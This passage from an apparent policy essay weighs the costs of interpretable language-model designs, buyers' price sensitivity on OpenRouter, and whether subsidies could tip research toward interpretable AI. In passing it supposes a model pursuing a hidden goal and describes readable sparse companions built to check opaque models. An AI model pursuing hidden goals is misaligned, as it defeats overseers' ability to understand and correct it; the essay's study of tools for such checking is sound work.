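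Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. An ordinary transformer needed 2.13 billion tokens to reach about the same prediction error as the smaller model, and 3 billion to match the larger one. ParityTransformers also take 1.47 times as long to process each token at the smaller size and 1.22 times as long at the larger. Multiplying the token and time ratios gives a training time about 14 times that of an ordinary transformer for the smaller model and 8 times for the larger. These are the ends of the range that Mack and colleagues report.

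The decline from 14 to 8 is encouraging, but two model sizes can't establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards. The speed penalty is better evidence that research can close a gap. A version of the larger model with a stored dictionary trained 3.15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and computing the dictionary's entries instead of storing them removed most of that slowdown.

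In return, people can see everything that enters each MLP. The features aren't labeled, however, so somebody still has to work out what each one means. The attention steps are as opaque as before. When Mack and colleagues put the dictionary in front of attention, the features became harder to interpret.

They compared the design with *sparse autoencoders*, a method that learns a dictionary of features from an opaque network that has already been trained. Changing the output on three well-studied tasks took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to the autoencoder's. But the ParityTransformer did worse on an automated test of how easily its features can be explained, so making features part of the computation doesn't reliably make them easier for people to understand.

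### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, does give names to many of its concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, insert a concept layer between a transformer and its output layer. It splits the transformer's final list of numbers into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

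Here $\hat k$ is the sum of the active labelled concepts, $\hat u$ is the sum of the active unlabelled concepts, which the model discovers during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that neither captures. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. Suppose the token "court" gets 3 points from a concept labelled "constitutional law", 1 point from unlabelled concepts and half a point from the remainder. Setting the law concept to zero in this layer lowers the score by exactly 3.

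Labelling the concepts also took a large effort. A language model tagged a sample of the training text, and the team merged hundreds of millions of tags into 33,732 labels. A smaller model then applied the labels to more than a trillion tokens. To check a sample of 100 labels, the team showed people only the words most closely associated with each one. People judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of ratings and to be incoherent in 17%.

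The concept layer makes up 89% of the model's parameters when the transformer beneath it has 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The share falls because each concept's entry grows in proportion to the network's width, while most of a transformer's weights connect neurons to one another, so their number grows with the square of the width. With the same concept library, the share would fall below 1% in a frontier model. However, even a small layer could harm performance if it discarded information that the output needs.

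To measure the layer's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without it. They used two kinds of transformer, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. They conclude that the layer slightly shifts the relation between computation and prediction error, and that this penalty doesn't grow with scale. The comparison is fair in one important respect, since the models in each pair share the same training data and basic design.

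However, the evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. Each series contains only four levels of computation. For the models with concepts, the highest level is about 31 times the lowest, although the paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much computation as the highest level. Its prediction error was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that the best-fitting curve predicted. The forecast was decent, but it concerns only Steerling-8B and doesn't show how well the same model would have done without a concept layer.

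The fitted curves also give very uncertain estimates of the prediction error that would remain with unlimited computation. For the models that predict the next token, the estimate is 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, this means that constraining the model would eventually make it much better, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept layer is far too large for the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. For the other kind of transformer, the 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47 with the layer and from 1.95 to 2.84 without it. These results are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a substantial lasting disadvantage.

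Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size from other companies, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B was within about 10% of their average.

Those models were trained on different data, though, which affects the scores a great deal. Steerling-8B beats the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but falls behind both if a single benchmark of school mathematics is excluded. It scored only 14% on that benchmark until a final stage of training with more mathematics raised its score to 44%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of five comparable models. Measuring the gap cleanly at this size would need an otherwise identical model without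 the concept layer.

Some of the shortfall looks temporary, because first attempts at a new architecture waste effort on mistakes that later attempts can avoid. Steerling-8B got worse at general knowledge during its main training run because the training schedule, which had looked fine in small tests, hid too many of the tokens. Madsen and colleagues corrected the schedule in the final stage, and the average score on their benchmarks rose by 10 percentage points. That stage also added mathematics and code, which would probably have helped an opaque model as well.

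The more serious limitation is that everything beneath the concept layer is an ordinary transformer. The layer can show that "constitutional law" favoured the word "court", but not how the transformer computed the concept's relevance. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Even within the layer, unlabelled concepts outnumber labelled ones three to one. Together, the two kinds account for about 88% of the output scores, by the team's measure. The team considered removing the remainder, which accounts for the rest, but kept it because performance suffered too much without it.

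### Where concept models get their ability

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that accuracy and interpretability conflict only because of how people have designed the models. They test this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measure *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

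A model that predicts from its concepts alone has more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque model. Adding a side channel, like the remainder in Steerling-8B, closes most of the gap. The authors' preferred design adds the two parts together:

$$f(z)=F(c(z))+r(z)$$

Here $z$ is the input, $c(z)$ gives the concepts, $F$ predicts from the concepts and $r$ is the side channel. Training lets $r$ correct the errors of $F$ but doesn't let it influence how $F$ learns. This keeps the side channel from learning the task first, which can happen when both parts train together and leaves the readable part contributing little to the output. In the new design, changing a concept affects the output about twice as much as it does with an unrestricted side channel.

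But when Barbiero and colleagues switch off the side channel, perplexity returns to about the level of the model with concepts alone. Most of the added fluency therefore comes from the side channel, which people can't read. The researchers' theory predicts this, since a concept bottleneck loses whatever its concepts leave out. The experiment shows that developers can add ability without spoiling the readable part, but not that people can read what was added.

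Barbiero and colleagues also analysed Steerling-8B from outside. Considering only its labelled concepts, they found that about 500, or 1.5% of the labels, account for nearly all of a prediction. That is still far more than a person can keep in mind. Performance got worse when they allowed only the 16 most active concepts, so even within a concept layer there is a tradeoff between performance and explanations short enough to use.

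### What counts as interpretable

*Tensor-transformers* are another design with a small estimated slowdown, 15% at worst. They replace some of the network's usual nonlinear steps with multiplications, so that researchers can analyse the weights with standard mathematical tools. Researchers would still have to work out what the weights mean.

| Design | Reported cost | What people can read | What stays opaque |
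|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Whole circuits for simple tasks | Much of any complex behaviour |
| ParityTransformer | 8 to 14 times the training computation | Unnamed features entering each MLP | Attention, and the meaning of many features |
| Steerling-8B | 4% of parameters, with an uncertain effect on performance | How much named concepts add to each output | The transformer beneath the concept layer |
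| Tensor-transformer | Slowdown of 15% at worst | The mathematical structure of the weights | What that structure means |

The gap a subsidy has to overcome depends on its eligibility rule, because a company that wants the money will choose the cheapest design that qualifies. If any model with a concept layer is eligible, the gap may be small enough for a modest subsidy to tip research, but towards models that are mostly opaque. If companies have to show complete circuits, the gap is at least 100, and part of it may be permanent.

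The right rule depends on the funder's concern. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might be satisfied with a list of concepts and their weights. Somebody who fears that a model is pursuing a hidden goal would need to see how the model reached its answer. Steerling-8B's labels help little with this, because nearly all of them describe topics and only eight belong to the category Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant.

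Companies could easily game a numerical standard. Suppose the rule required concepts to account for 95% of every output score. Steerling-8B would fail at 88%. Its developers could reach 100% by deleting the remainder and forcing everything through the concepts, though this would reduce performance. Because the measure also counts unlabelled concepts, the model would then pass even if its developers had not labelled any more of it.

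A funder would do better to pay for what people can do with the readable part. It could give an outside team access to a model and ask the team to predict failures on untried inputs, as the OpenAI researchers did with long lists. This would be harder for a company to fake, but it would be slow, since a single circuit for closing brackets took about a day to understand and a useful model has an enormous number of behaviours.

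The funder could instead start with an easy standard and tighten it every few years. Companies would begin with concept layers and move on to designs that expose more. This works only if the early research helps with the later designs. A concept library might carry over, but methods for naming concepts at the output may help little with tracing circuits. Companies might also build a business around the easy standard and then lobby to keep it.

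### Costs that research cannot remove

Even with a fixed standard, a research subsidy can close only the productivity gap G from the previous section. It cannot reduce the *lasting cost ratio*, R, which is the running-cost disadvantage that would remain however good the research became. If R is 2, the interpretable model will always need twice as much of some input, such as computation, to do the same work.

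For weight-sparse transformers, inactive neurons and immature software belong to G, while the difficulty of moving scattered weights around a chip belongs to R. The range of 100 to 1,000 combines G and R, so the size of R alone is unknown. For ParityTransformers, by contrast, most of the penalty is the extra text they need in training, which a company pays for once. If the larger model slows down in use about as much as in training, running it may cost only about 1.2 times as much as running an ordinary transformer.

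Donald's model of clean innovation allows for a lasting difference of this kind. Without knowledge spillovers, his equation 31 gives the productivity lead that the more expensive technology needs before research on it pays equally well. A simplified version of the derivation is enough here. Suppose both kinds of AI combine computation with labour, and let α now be computation's share of total cost. In the previous section, α was the share of revenue that pays for machines. The cost of a unit of output is then proportional to

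$$\frac{q^{\alpha}}{A^{1-\alpha}}$$

where $q$ is the cost of the computation the technology needs and $A$ is its productivity. For the interpretable technology, $q$ is R times as large. The two technologies cost the same when its productivity advantage exactly offsets this:

$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{1-\alpha}=R^{\alpha}\quad\text{so}\quad\frac{A_c}{A_d}=R^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

Equal costs mean equal sales, and research profits follow sales, so this is also the tipping threshold. If R is 1, the interpretable technology only has to catch up, as in the previous section. If R is larger, it has to overtake the opaque technology by the amount in the formula and stay that far ahead.

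Suppose R is 100. If computation is a third of total cost, the interpretable technology starts out 4.6 times as expensive and needs a tenfold productivity lead to make up for this. If computation is 80% of total cost, it starts out about 40 times as expensive. Productivity also reduces the cost much less in this case, because its exponent in the formula is only 0.2, so the required lead is 100 million-fold.

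| Lasting cost ratio, R | Lead needed at α = 1/3 | Lead needed at α = 1/2 | Lead needed at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

A small but lasting need for extra computation can therefore matter a lot if computation makes up most of the total cost. If R is 1.2, meaning the interpretable technology needs 20% more computation than the opaque one, and computation is 80% of total cost, the interpretable technology has to become twice as productive as the opaque one. This gives a funder a reason to prefer designs that run efficiently on existing chips, even if their present gap in training cost is larger.

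The most extreme numbers depend on the model's assumption that research makes labour more productive but doesn't reduce the amount of computation needed. That may not suit AI, where much research does reduce computation. If all of the research saved computation, the required lead would be R, whatever computation's share of cost. A lead of 100 is far smaller than 100 million, but it is still formidable, since the interpretable technology would have to be 100 times better than its rival at saving computation in every other respect.

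### From computing costs to a productivity gap

For the same reason, the computing costs that these papers report are only rough stand-ins for G. In the model above, needing M times as much computation raises the cost of output by a factor of $M^{\alpha}$, while a productivity gap of G raises it by $G^{1-\alpha}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$G=M^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

The productivity gap equals the ratio of computing costs only if computation is half of total cost. If computing costs eight times as much, the gap is 2.8 when computation is a third of total cost and about 4,100 when it is 80%. The subsidies these gaps imply differ just as widely.

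It also matters whether a company pays for the extra computation only in training or with every answer. The ParityTransformer's eightfold cost applies to training, so a company with a billion users can spread it over all of them, but a small company with a specialised product may not be able to. The weight-sparse transformer's extra cost applies to every answer as well as to training, so having more customers doesn't lower the extra cost of each answer.

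Finally, the comparisons use models far smaller than frontier models and match them by average prediction error. Two models with the same average error can differ in the ability a buyer is paying for, such as writing correct code. A cost ratio also assumes that the interpretable model can reach the required level with enough spending. The researchers who built weight-sparse transformers doubt that those models can. If a hospital needs a frontier model's ability to diagnose rare diseases, a weaker interpretable model is no use to it at any price, and a finite G understates the gap.

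## Whether buyers would substitute interpretable AI for opaque AI

A better interpretable model attracts research only if it also attracts customers. The argument's second premise is that it would, because buyers treat interpretable and opaque AI as substitutes. How many customers it would attract depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If an interpretable model becomes 10% cheaper relative to an opaque one that does the same job, the ratio of interpretable to opaque use rises by 37% when ε is 3 and by 12% when ε is 1.1.

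To measure ε directly, economists would need a market where both kinds of model compete and their prices change for reasons unrelated to quality. No such market exists, because hardly anybody sells interpretable language models. What economists have estimated is the *own-price elasticity* of ordinary models, the percentage change in a product's use when its price rises by 1%. In a market with two technologies, the own-price elasticity of one of them is

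$$-\left[(1-s)\,\varepsilon+s\,\eta\right]$$

where $s$ is its share of spending and $\eta$ is the elasticity of total demand for AI. If a newcomer has only 2% of spending, its own-price elasticity is very close to −ε, because its price hardly affects how much AI people buy in total.

η is easy to confuse with ε. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports an elasticity that fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. This elasticity measures how much more AI people buy when AI in general gets cheaper, so it is weak evidence of which AI they choose.

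### What buyers did when prices changed

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Better models usually cost more, which hides the effect of price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares companies that charge different prices to host the same open model, one whose weights anyone can download. It finds an own-price elasticity of −1.11, so a host that charges 10% less handles about 12% more text.

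That estimate is low for sellers of an identical model. If buyers cared only about price, a small discount would win most of the market. But hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate captures only day-to-day reactions. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can pick a host for buyers.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, looks at switching between different models over 27 weeks. Lisk combines each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, and sorts these into open and proprietary groups. When one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3%, but use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%.

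His coefficients imply an elasticity of substitution of about 1 between products in the same group and only 0.2 between the two groups. An elasticity of 0.2 would make open and proprietary AI complements in the tipping model, but it seems more likely that weekly data miss slow switching. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter usage in March 2026 to more than half by July. The models also improved over that period, so price can't explain the whole shift, but many buyers evidently do switch between the groups.

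OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a much larger price change. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, Luna and Terra, two cheaper versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, were half price on OpenRouter. OpenAI also cut their list prices on 30 July, so for most of that period Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of the undiscounted Sol version rose by about 10%.

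Those jumps correspond to elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. Both figures are rough because the models had been on sale for less than three weeks and were probably gaining users anyway. About three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models.

These models don't differ in how well people can read their computation, so the estimates don't measure ε for interpretable AI. The estimates also cover a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter at just under 1% of spending or use in the market for running language models, and its customers are mostly app developers rather than hospitals or banks.

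A funder could get better evidence by paying a company to sell a model both with and without a concept layer and to vary the price difference randomly across customers. This experiment would cost far less than a tipping subsidy and would show whether such a subsidy could work.

### Buyers who want capability per dollar

Suppose buyers don't care whether they can read a model. An interpretable model is then just a more expensive way to get the same answers. If the two kinds would split the market equally at equal prices, the interpretable model's share of use depends on its price and on ε:

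| Price relative to an equally capable opaque model | ε = 1.1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 46% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 times | 32% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 7% | 0.1% | Almost none |

If the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 10, an interpretable model priced 15% above its opaque competitor gets a fifth of the market. That price difference corresponds to about the worst slowdown expected of tensor-transformers.

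At the lowest elasticity, ε = 1.1, a funder would need a subsidy of only about 5% to redirect research toward interpretable AI despite a twofold productivity gap. But the two kinds of AI would then be only weak substitutes, so opaque AI would keep spreading.

Recent pricing suggests that many buyers compare capability per dollar. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reports that customers have lately seemed much more interested in price, and that cheap Chinese models have put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of quality against cost per task, and notes that without its 80% price cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

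Buyers also switch quickly to a better version of a model they already use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of its predecessor fell almost one for one as use of the new version grew, while use of rival companies' models barely changed. An interpretable model might therefore win customers more easily if an established company offered it as the next version of a familiar product. A start-up offering the same model would also have to overcome buyers' habits and their doubts about support.

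A lag in capability can hurt sales of an interpretable model more than a higher price. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each buyer has a minimum quality and will pay nothing for a model below it. Suppose these minimums are spread evenly between 40 and 60 on some test. An opaque model that scores 60 satisfies every buyer. An interpretable model that scores 55 loses a quarter of them whatever its price, and must compete on price for the rest.

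If interpretable models lagged behind the frontier, the number of buyers they lost would depend on what buyers use AI for. On the capability index that Demirer and colleagues use, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but models that scored about 0.6 or less processed 90% of the text on OpenRouter. The models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those used for translation scored 0.32. An interpretable model somewhat behind the frontier could still do most translation if it were cheap enough.

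### Buyers who pay for models they can audit

Some buyers may value interpretability itself. One researcher who works on tensor-transformers expects a multi-billion-dollar market for fully interpretable models even if they are ten times less efficient. Banks, hospitals and electricity grids could use narrow models that engineers can debug and trust, while opaque models do work that is low-stakes or easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. A company looking for biological signs of dementia might be willing to train a model for ten times as long if it could then see which signs the model had found.

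The tenfold computing cost matters less for specialised models because they are small. The researcher estimates that typical medical-imaging networks have 10 to 150 million parameters, far fewer than a general language model. If computation makes up 2% of the price of a diagnostic product, multiplying its cost by ten raises the price by only 18%.

The weak point is the condition that the models be fully interpretable. No current design meets it, as the researcher concedes, and a hospital may not pay much for a model that is only partly interpretable. Radiology products already come with post-hoc explanations, usually heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the result. If hospitals and regulators accept those, hospitals have little reason to pay for anything better.

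Market data don't show whether buyers would pay for interpretability. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than proprietary ones of similar measured capability, yet handled less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter for most of 2025. Many buyers were evidently willing to pay about ten times as much for something the benchmarks don't measure, perhaps privacy, support or a trusted brand. Some of the premium may also reflect abilities that the benchmarks miss.

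People who do high-stakes work don't necessarily spend more on AI, either. Legal users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, about the same as translators, while search-engine marketers paid $1.40. Large law firms probably buy their AI elsewhere, but these prices give some reason to doubt that every high-stakes profession will pay extra.

Even a small group of committed buyers would make a tipping subsidy cheaper. Relative research profits follow relative sales, so if buyers who insist on interpretable AI account for a fraction θ of all spending, the subsidy multiple never has to exceed about

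$$S=\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}$$

If committed buyers account for 10% of spending, the required multiple is 9, however large the productivity gap. Without them, a hundredfold gap would require a multiple of more than 460 at ε = 3. Committed buyers don't shorten the subsidy, though, because interpretable models still have to catch up before everyone else will switch. If nobody pays for that, interpretable AI will probably remain a specialist industry alongside a much larger opaque one.

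Regulation could enlarge the specialist industry. The tensor-network researcher gives the example of mammography. The American College of Radiology began offering voluntary accreditation for image quality in 1987. Only half of providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. A working interpretable product could similarly give regulators a standard to require. They can't reasonably require interpretability while no such product exists.

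### When companies pay for safer models

How much a company will pay for an auditable model depends partly on what errors cost it. Tsoy works this out for safety training. In his model, a company that uses AI has a cost per unit of output of

$$c=a+\frac{b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

$n$ is the amount of safety data the AI provider trains on, and $k$ is the amount the company adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data are less relevant to the company's work. The second term is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. Its size depends on $b$, and β determines how fast it shrinks as data accumulate.

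Each company adds data until the total, $k+n^{\rho}$, reaches a target:

$$k_m=\left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

where $A$ is how strongly its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a unit of data. If β is 1, accidents that cost four times as much double the target. If the provider has already done enough, the company adds nothing.

Competition has two opposing effects on how much safety data each company aims to have. A company that cuts its accident costs takes business from its rivals, so it gains more from the cut than the industry as a whole does. With five companies, a similarity of 0.5 between their products (on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each aims for about 1.5 times the safety data that would maximise their joint profit. But competition also lowers profits, which gives each company less reason to invest. As the five companies' products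 go from unrelated to fairly similar, the amount of safety data each aims for falls by about a quarter, and it recovers only slightly when the products become nearly identical.

Tsoy argues that competition between AI providers lowers their fees without changing how much they invest in safety, as long as customers find it costly to switch. If switching were free, price competition would eliminate the providers' profits. When companies use open models instead, total safety investment is generally lower, because no provider does the training for all of them.

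How much a buyer will pay for interpretability also depends on the losses it would prevent. Suppose an opaque model's mistakes cost a bank $3 per loan application, and an interpretable model would let staff catch two-thirds of them. The bank should pay up to $2 more per application for the interpretable model. If the bank can first halve the mistakes with its own training data, the interpretable model is worth only $1 more. Cheaper ways to prevent errors therefore reduce demand for interpretable AI, even among buyers who care about safety.

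Tsoy finds that moving a fixed amount of liability from the companies to the provider changes the fees but not the investment, because the provider passes the cost on. A government that wanted hospitals to demand interpretable models would therefore probably have to increase the total penalty for errors, rather than shift the existing one to AI developers.

The model is less useful for predicting whether buyers would switch architectures. It assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, and it includes only one kind of AI, so it has no elasticity of substitution between kinds. The demand it describes also comes from a company's own losses. That demand is likely to be weakest when the risk is a catastrophe, which is what most worries many supporters of interpretability, because most of the damage would fall on people who neither buy nor sell the AI.

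### Interpretable models that check opaque ones

Interpretable AI could also be useful to people who plan to keep using opaque AI. Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who built weight-sparse transformers, have tried training one as a readable companion to an existing ordinary (dense) transformer. A *bridge* connects the two models before each attention step and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts it back.

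During training, the researchers run hybrids in which the computation crosses from one model to the other at a single point. They adjust the sparse model so that the hybrids give nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone. If this works well, a person can treat a computation in the sparse model as a readable version of what the dense model does. The results are preliminary, and matching predictions doesn't prove that both models compute them the same way.

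Bridges make interpretable and opaque AI complements. Each new dense model needs its own sparse companion, so progress in opaque AI creates work for interpretable AI. A better companion also makes the dense model easier to sell to a cautious hospital. Research on the lagging technology is then more profitable than research on the leading one, by about 26% if the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 0.5 and the leading technology is twice as advanced.

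That calculation assumes buyers need both an opaque model and a readable companion to check it. Most companies can now sell an opaque model without the companion, so better opaque models don't automatically create demand for checking. A law requiring checks would create that demand, and so would customers who refused to buy without them.

A sparse companion would then compete with post-hoc tools that do the same job. The two differ little, since Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as a kind of sparse autoencoder. Interpretable models could therefore complement opaque models but be close substitutes for post-hoc methods. If so, the productivity gap that matters to a funder is between a sparse companion and the best post-hoc tool.

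### What happens when the subsidy ends

Different uses of AI resemble different cases, so the same subsidy could have a lasting effect in one market and none in another.

| Use of AI | What buyers mainly want | Likely result when the subsidy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | High capability at a reasonable price | Buyers return to opaque models unless interpretable ones have passed the threshold |
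| Translation and role-play | Adequate quality at a low price | The same, but running costs matter more than a lag in capability |
| Lending and medical imaging | Good results they can defend | Some buyers stay, especially if the law requires an audit |
| Scientific discovery | The explanation itself | Buyers stay if the model is readable enough to provide one |
| Checking frontier models | A readable companion to an opaque model | Demand continues as long as somebody requires the checks |

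The GPT-5.6 discount hints at how many customers stay after a price rises again. OpenRouter found that 32% of those who used Luna or Terra during the discount were still using them in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Total daily use was 38% higher than during the discount, so the customers who stayed must have included some very large ones. But permanent cuts in list prices still left Luna 80% cheaper than at launch, so a subsidy that ended completely would probably keep fewer customers.

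Buyers who stay with interpretable AI are likely to be those with a particular need for it. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an analysis of OpenRouter data by the investment firm a16z, finds that early users who discover a model that suits them tend to keep using it, while later users move on to newer models. A laboratory that needs explanations could stay with interpretable AI for the same reason, but a programmer who chose it only because it was cheap would be less likely to stay.

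Programming makes up nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data, and role-play and general technology questions make up about 15% each. OpenRouter overstates programming's share of AI use across the economy, but capability and price are probably the main considerations in most other commercial use too. The second premise is therefore plausible for most of the market. The most capable general models compete there, so a funder worried about those models would have to make interpretable AI nearly as good and as cheap as opaque AI. A funder worried about loan decisions or medical scans could settle for a lasting specialist market.

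## Whether interpretability research has increasing returns

A subsidy can win customers for interpretable AI while it lasts, but researchers will stay afterwards only if earlier progress makes further work worth doing. The argument's third premise is that earlier progress does this. The evidence is fairly good for post-hoc methods, where researchers have improved one another's tools within months. There are only a few examples for interpretable architectures, and researchers still disagree about which parts of a network to explain.

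### Four sources of increasing returns

People use "increasing returns" for several different things that can happen as a technology grows.

In *cumulative research*, later researchers start from earlier results. If somebody finds a faster way to train sparse networks, the next person starts with that method.

*Fixed costs* per user fall as the number of users rises. If a library of concept labels costs $2 million to build, ten companies that split the cost equally pay $200,000 each, even if nobody improves the library.

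*Learning by doing* comes from making the product. Guide Labs discovered only during Steerling-8B's full-size training run that the schedule hid too many tokens, and will presumably avoid that mistake next time.

*A shared pool of people and tools* makes it easier to start a project. A company can hire graduates who already know the methods, and those graduates can use software that others have debugged.

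The tipping model includes cumulative research. It also includes fixed costs, through the market-size effect, because an invention takes the same effort however many people buy it. The basic model leaves out learning by doing and the shared pool, but either could raise the chance that a research project succeeds. That would matter a lot, since in the earlier example, halving the success rate of clean research lengthened the subsidy from about 35 to 122 years.

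How much cumulative research does tipping need? In the 2012 model, a machine that is twice as good gets an improvement that is twice as large. To see what happens if research builds on its past less strongly, suppose that a success adds an amount of quality proportional to $A^{\kappa}$, and that the inventor earns in proportion to what she adds. The original model has κ = 1. If κ is 0, every success adds the same amount, however advanced the technology. A negative κ means that improvements shrink as the technology advances, perhaps because researchers have used up the easy ideas. The relative reward for clean research is then

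$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}\approx G^{-\left[(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)-(1-\kappa)\right]}$$

The leading technology attracts the research only if the expression in square brackets is positive. With α = 1/3, this gives the following thresholds:

| Elasticity, ε | κ must exceed | S for a twofold gap if κ = 1 | S for a twofold gap if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 1.05 | No lock-in |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
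| 3 | −0.33 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | −5 | 64 | 45 |

So research doesn't need to build on itself as much if buyers switch easily. At ε = 3, tipping is possible even if research doesn't build on itself (κ = 0), because the leader's larger market is enough to keep researchers there. At ε = 1.1, research has to be almost as cumulative as in the original model. A low κ also reduces the subsidy needed, but it equally weakens the incentive for researchers to stay with interpretable AI once it is ahead.

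These figures assume that κ is the same for both technologies. It would be worse for a funder if opaque research built on itself and interpretability research didn't. Suppose κ is 1 for opaque models and 0.5 for interpretable ones. If both kinds of model become four times as good, the reward for interpretability research halves relative to the reward for opaque research. The tipping threshold therefore becomes harder to reach as AI advances, and a subsidy that was big enough one year may be too small a few years later.

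### Why a growing field is weak evidence

If interpretability research has increasing returns, a researcher should produce more per year as past results accumulate. We should also see researchers extending older methods instead of replacing them, and explaining a given behaviour should take less work as the field's total past effort grows.

The figures that people usually cite count researchers and papers, which doesn't show whether returns are increasing. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The *Reverse engineering* page of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in that part of the field. The review's overview, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, counts 33 papers on reverse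 engineering, 9 on extracting what a model knows and 11 on detecting lies. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists more than 200 papers on interpretability methods with practical uses.

There seems to be no published total for interpretability research funding, but private companies are interested. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed an acquisition or a partnership with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

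A field can attract more inputs, such as researchers and money, while each researcher achieves less. If 10 people make 10 useful discoveries in a year and 300 people make 200 in a year some years later, the number of discoveries has risen twentyfold, but the number per person has fallen by a third. The additional people may have joined because AI became more powerful and more worrying, or because companies were hiring.

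Counting papers doesn't settle whether interpretability research has increasing returns. The review's figures imply one reverse-engineering paper for every three to six researchers, but a shallow review misses some papers, and a single year can't show a trend. A count also gives the same weight to a method that hundreds of people use and one that nobody tries again.

### Research that built on earlier work

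The clearest example among interpretable architectures starts with the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained in 2025. In 2026, Drori introduced a small model that joins a sparse core to an ordinary output layer, which recovers some of the performance lost to sparsity. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) then used both models to study whether a person could understand a single weight, without having to train a sparse model themselves.

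They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model read the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to pick out the places where the weight mattered. One weight in Drori's model, for example, matters mostly around words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

To test a program, the researchers restored the weight only in the places the program picked out. The program passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also had to pick out no more than half of the text, since a program that always answers "yes" would explain nothing.

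On text that the language model hadn't seen, the descriptions reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from Drori's. The rate was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. Pythia's rate would have been 12% on the text used to write the descriptions.

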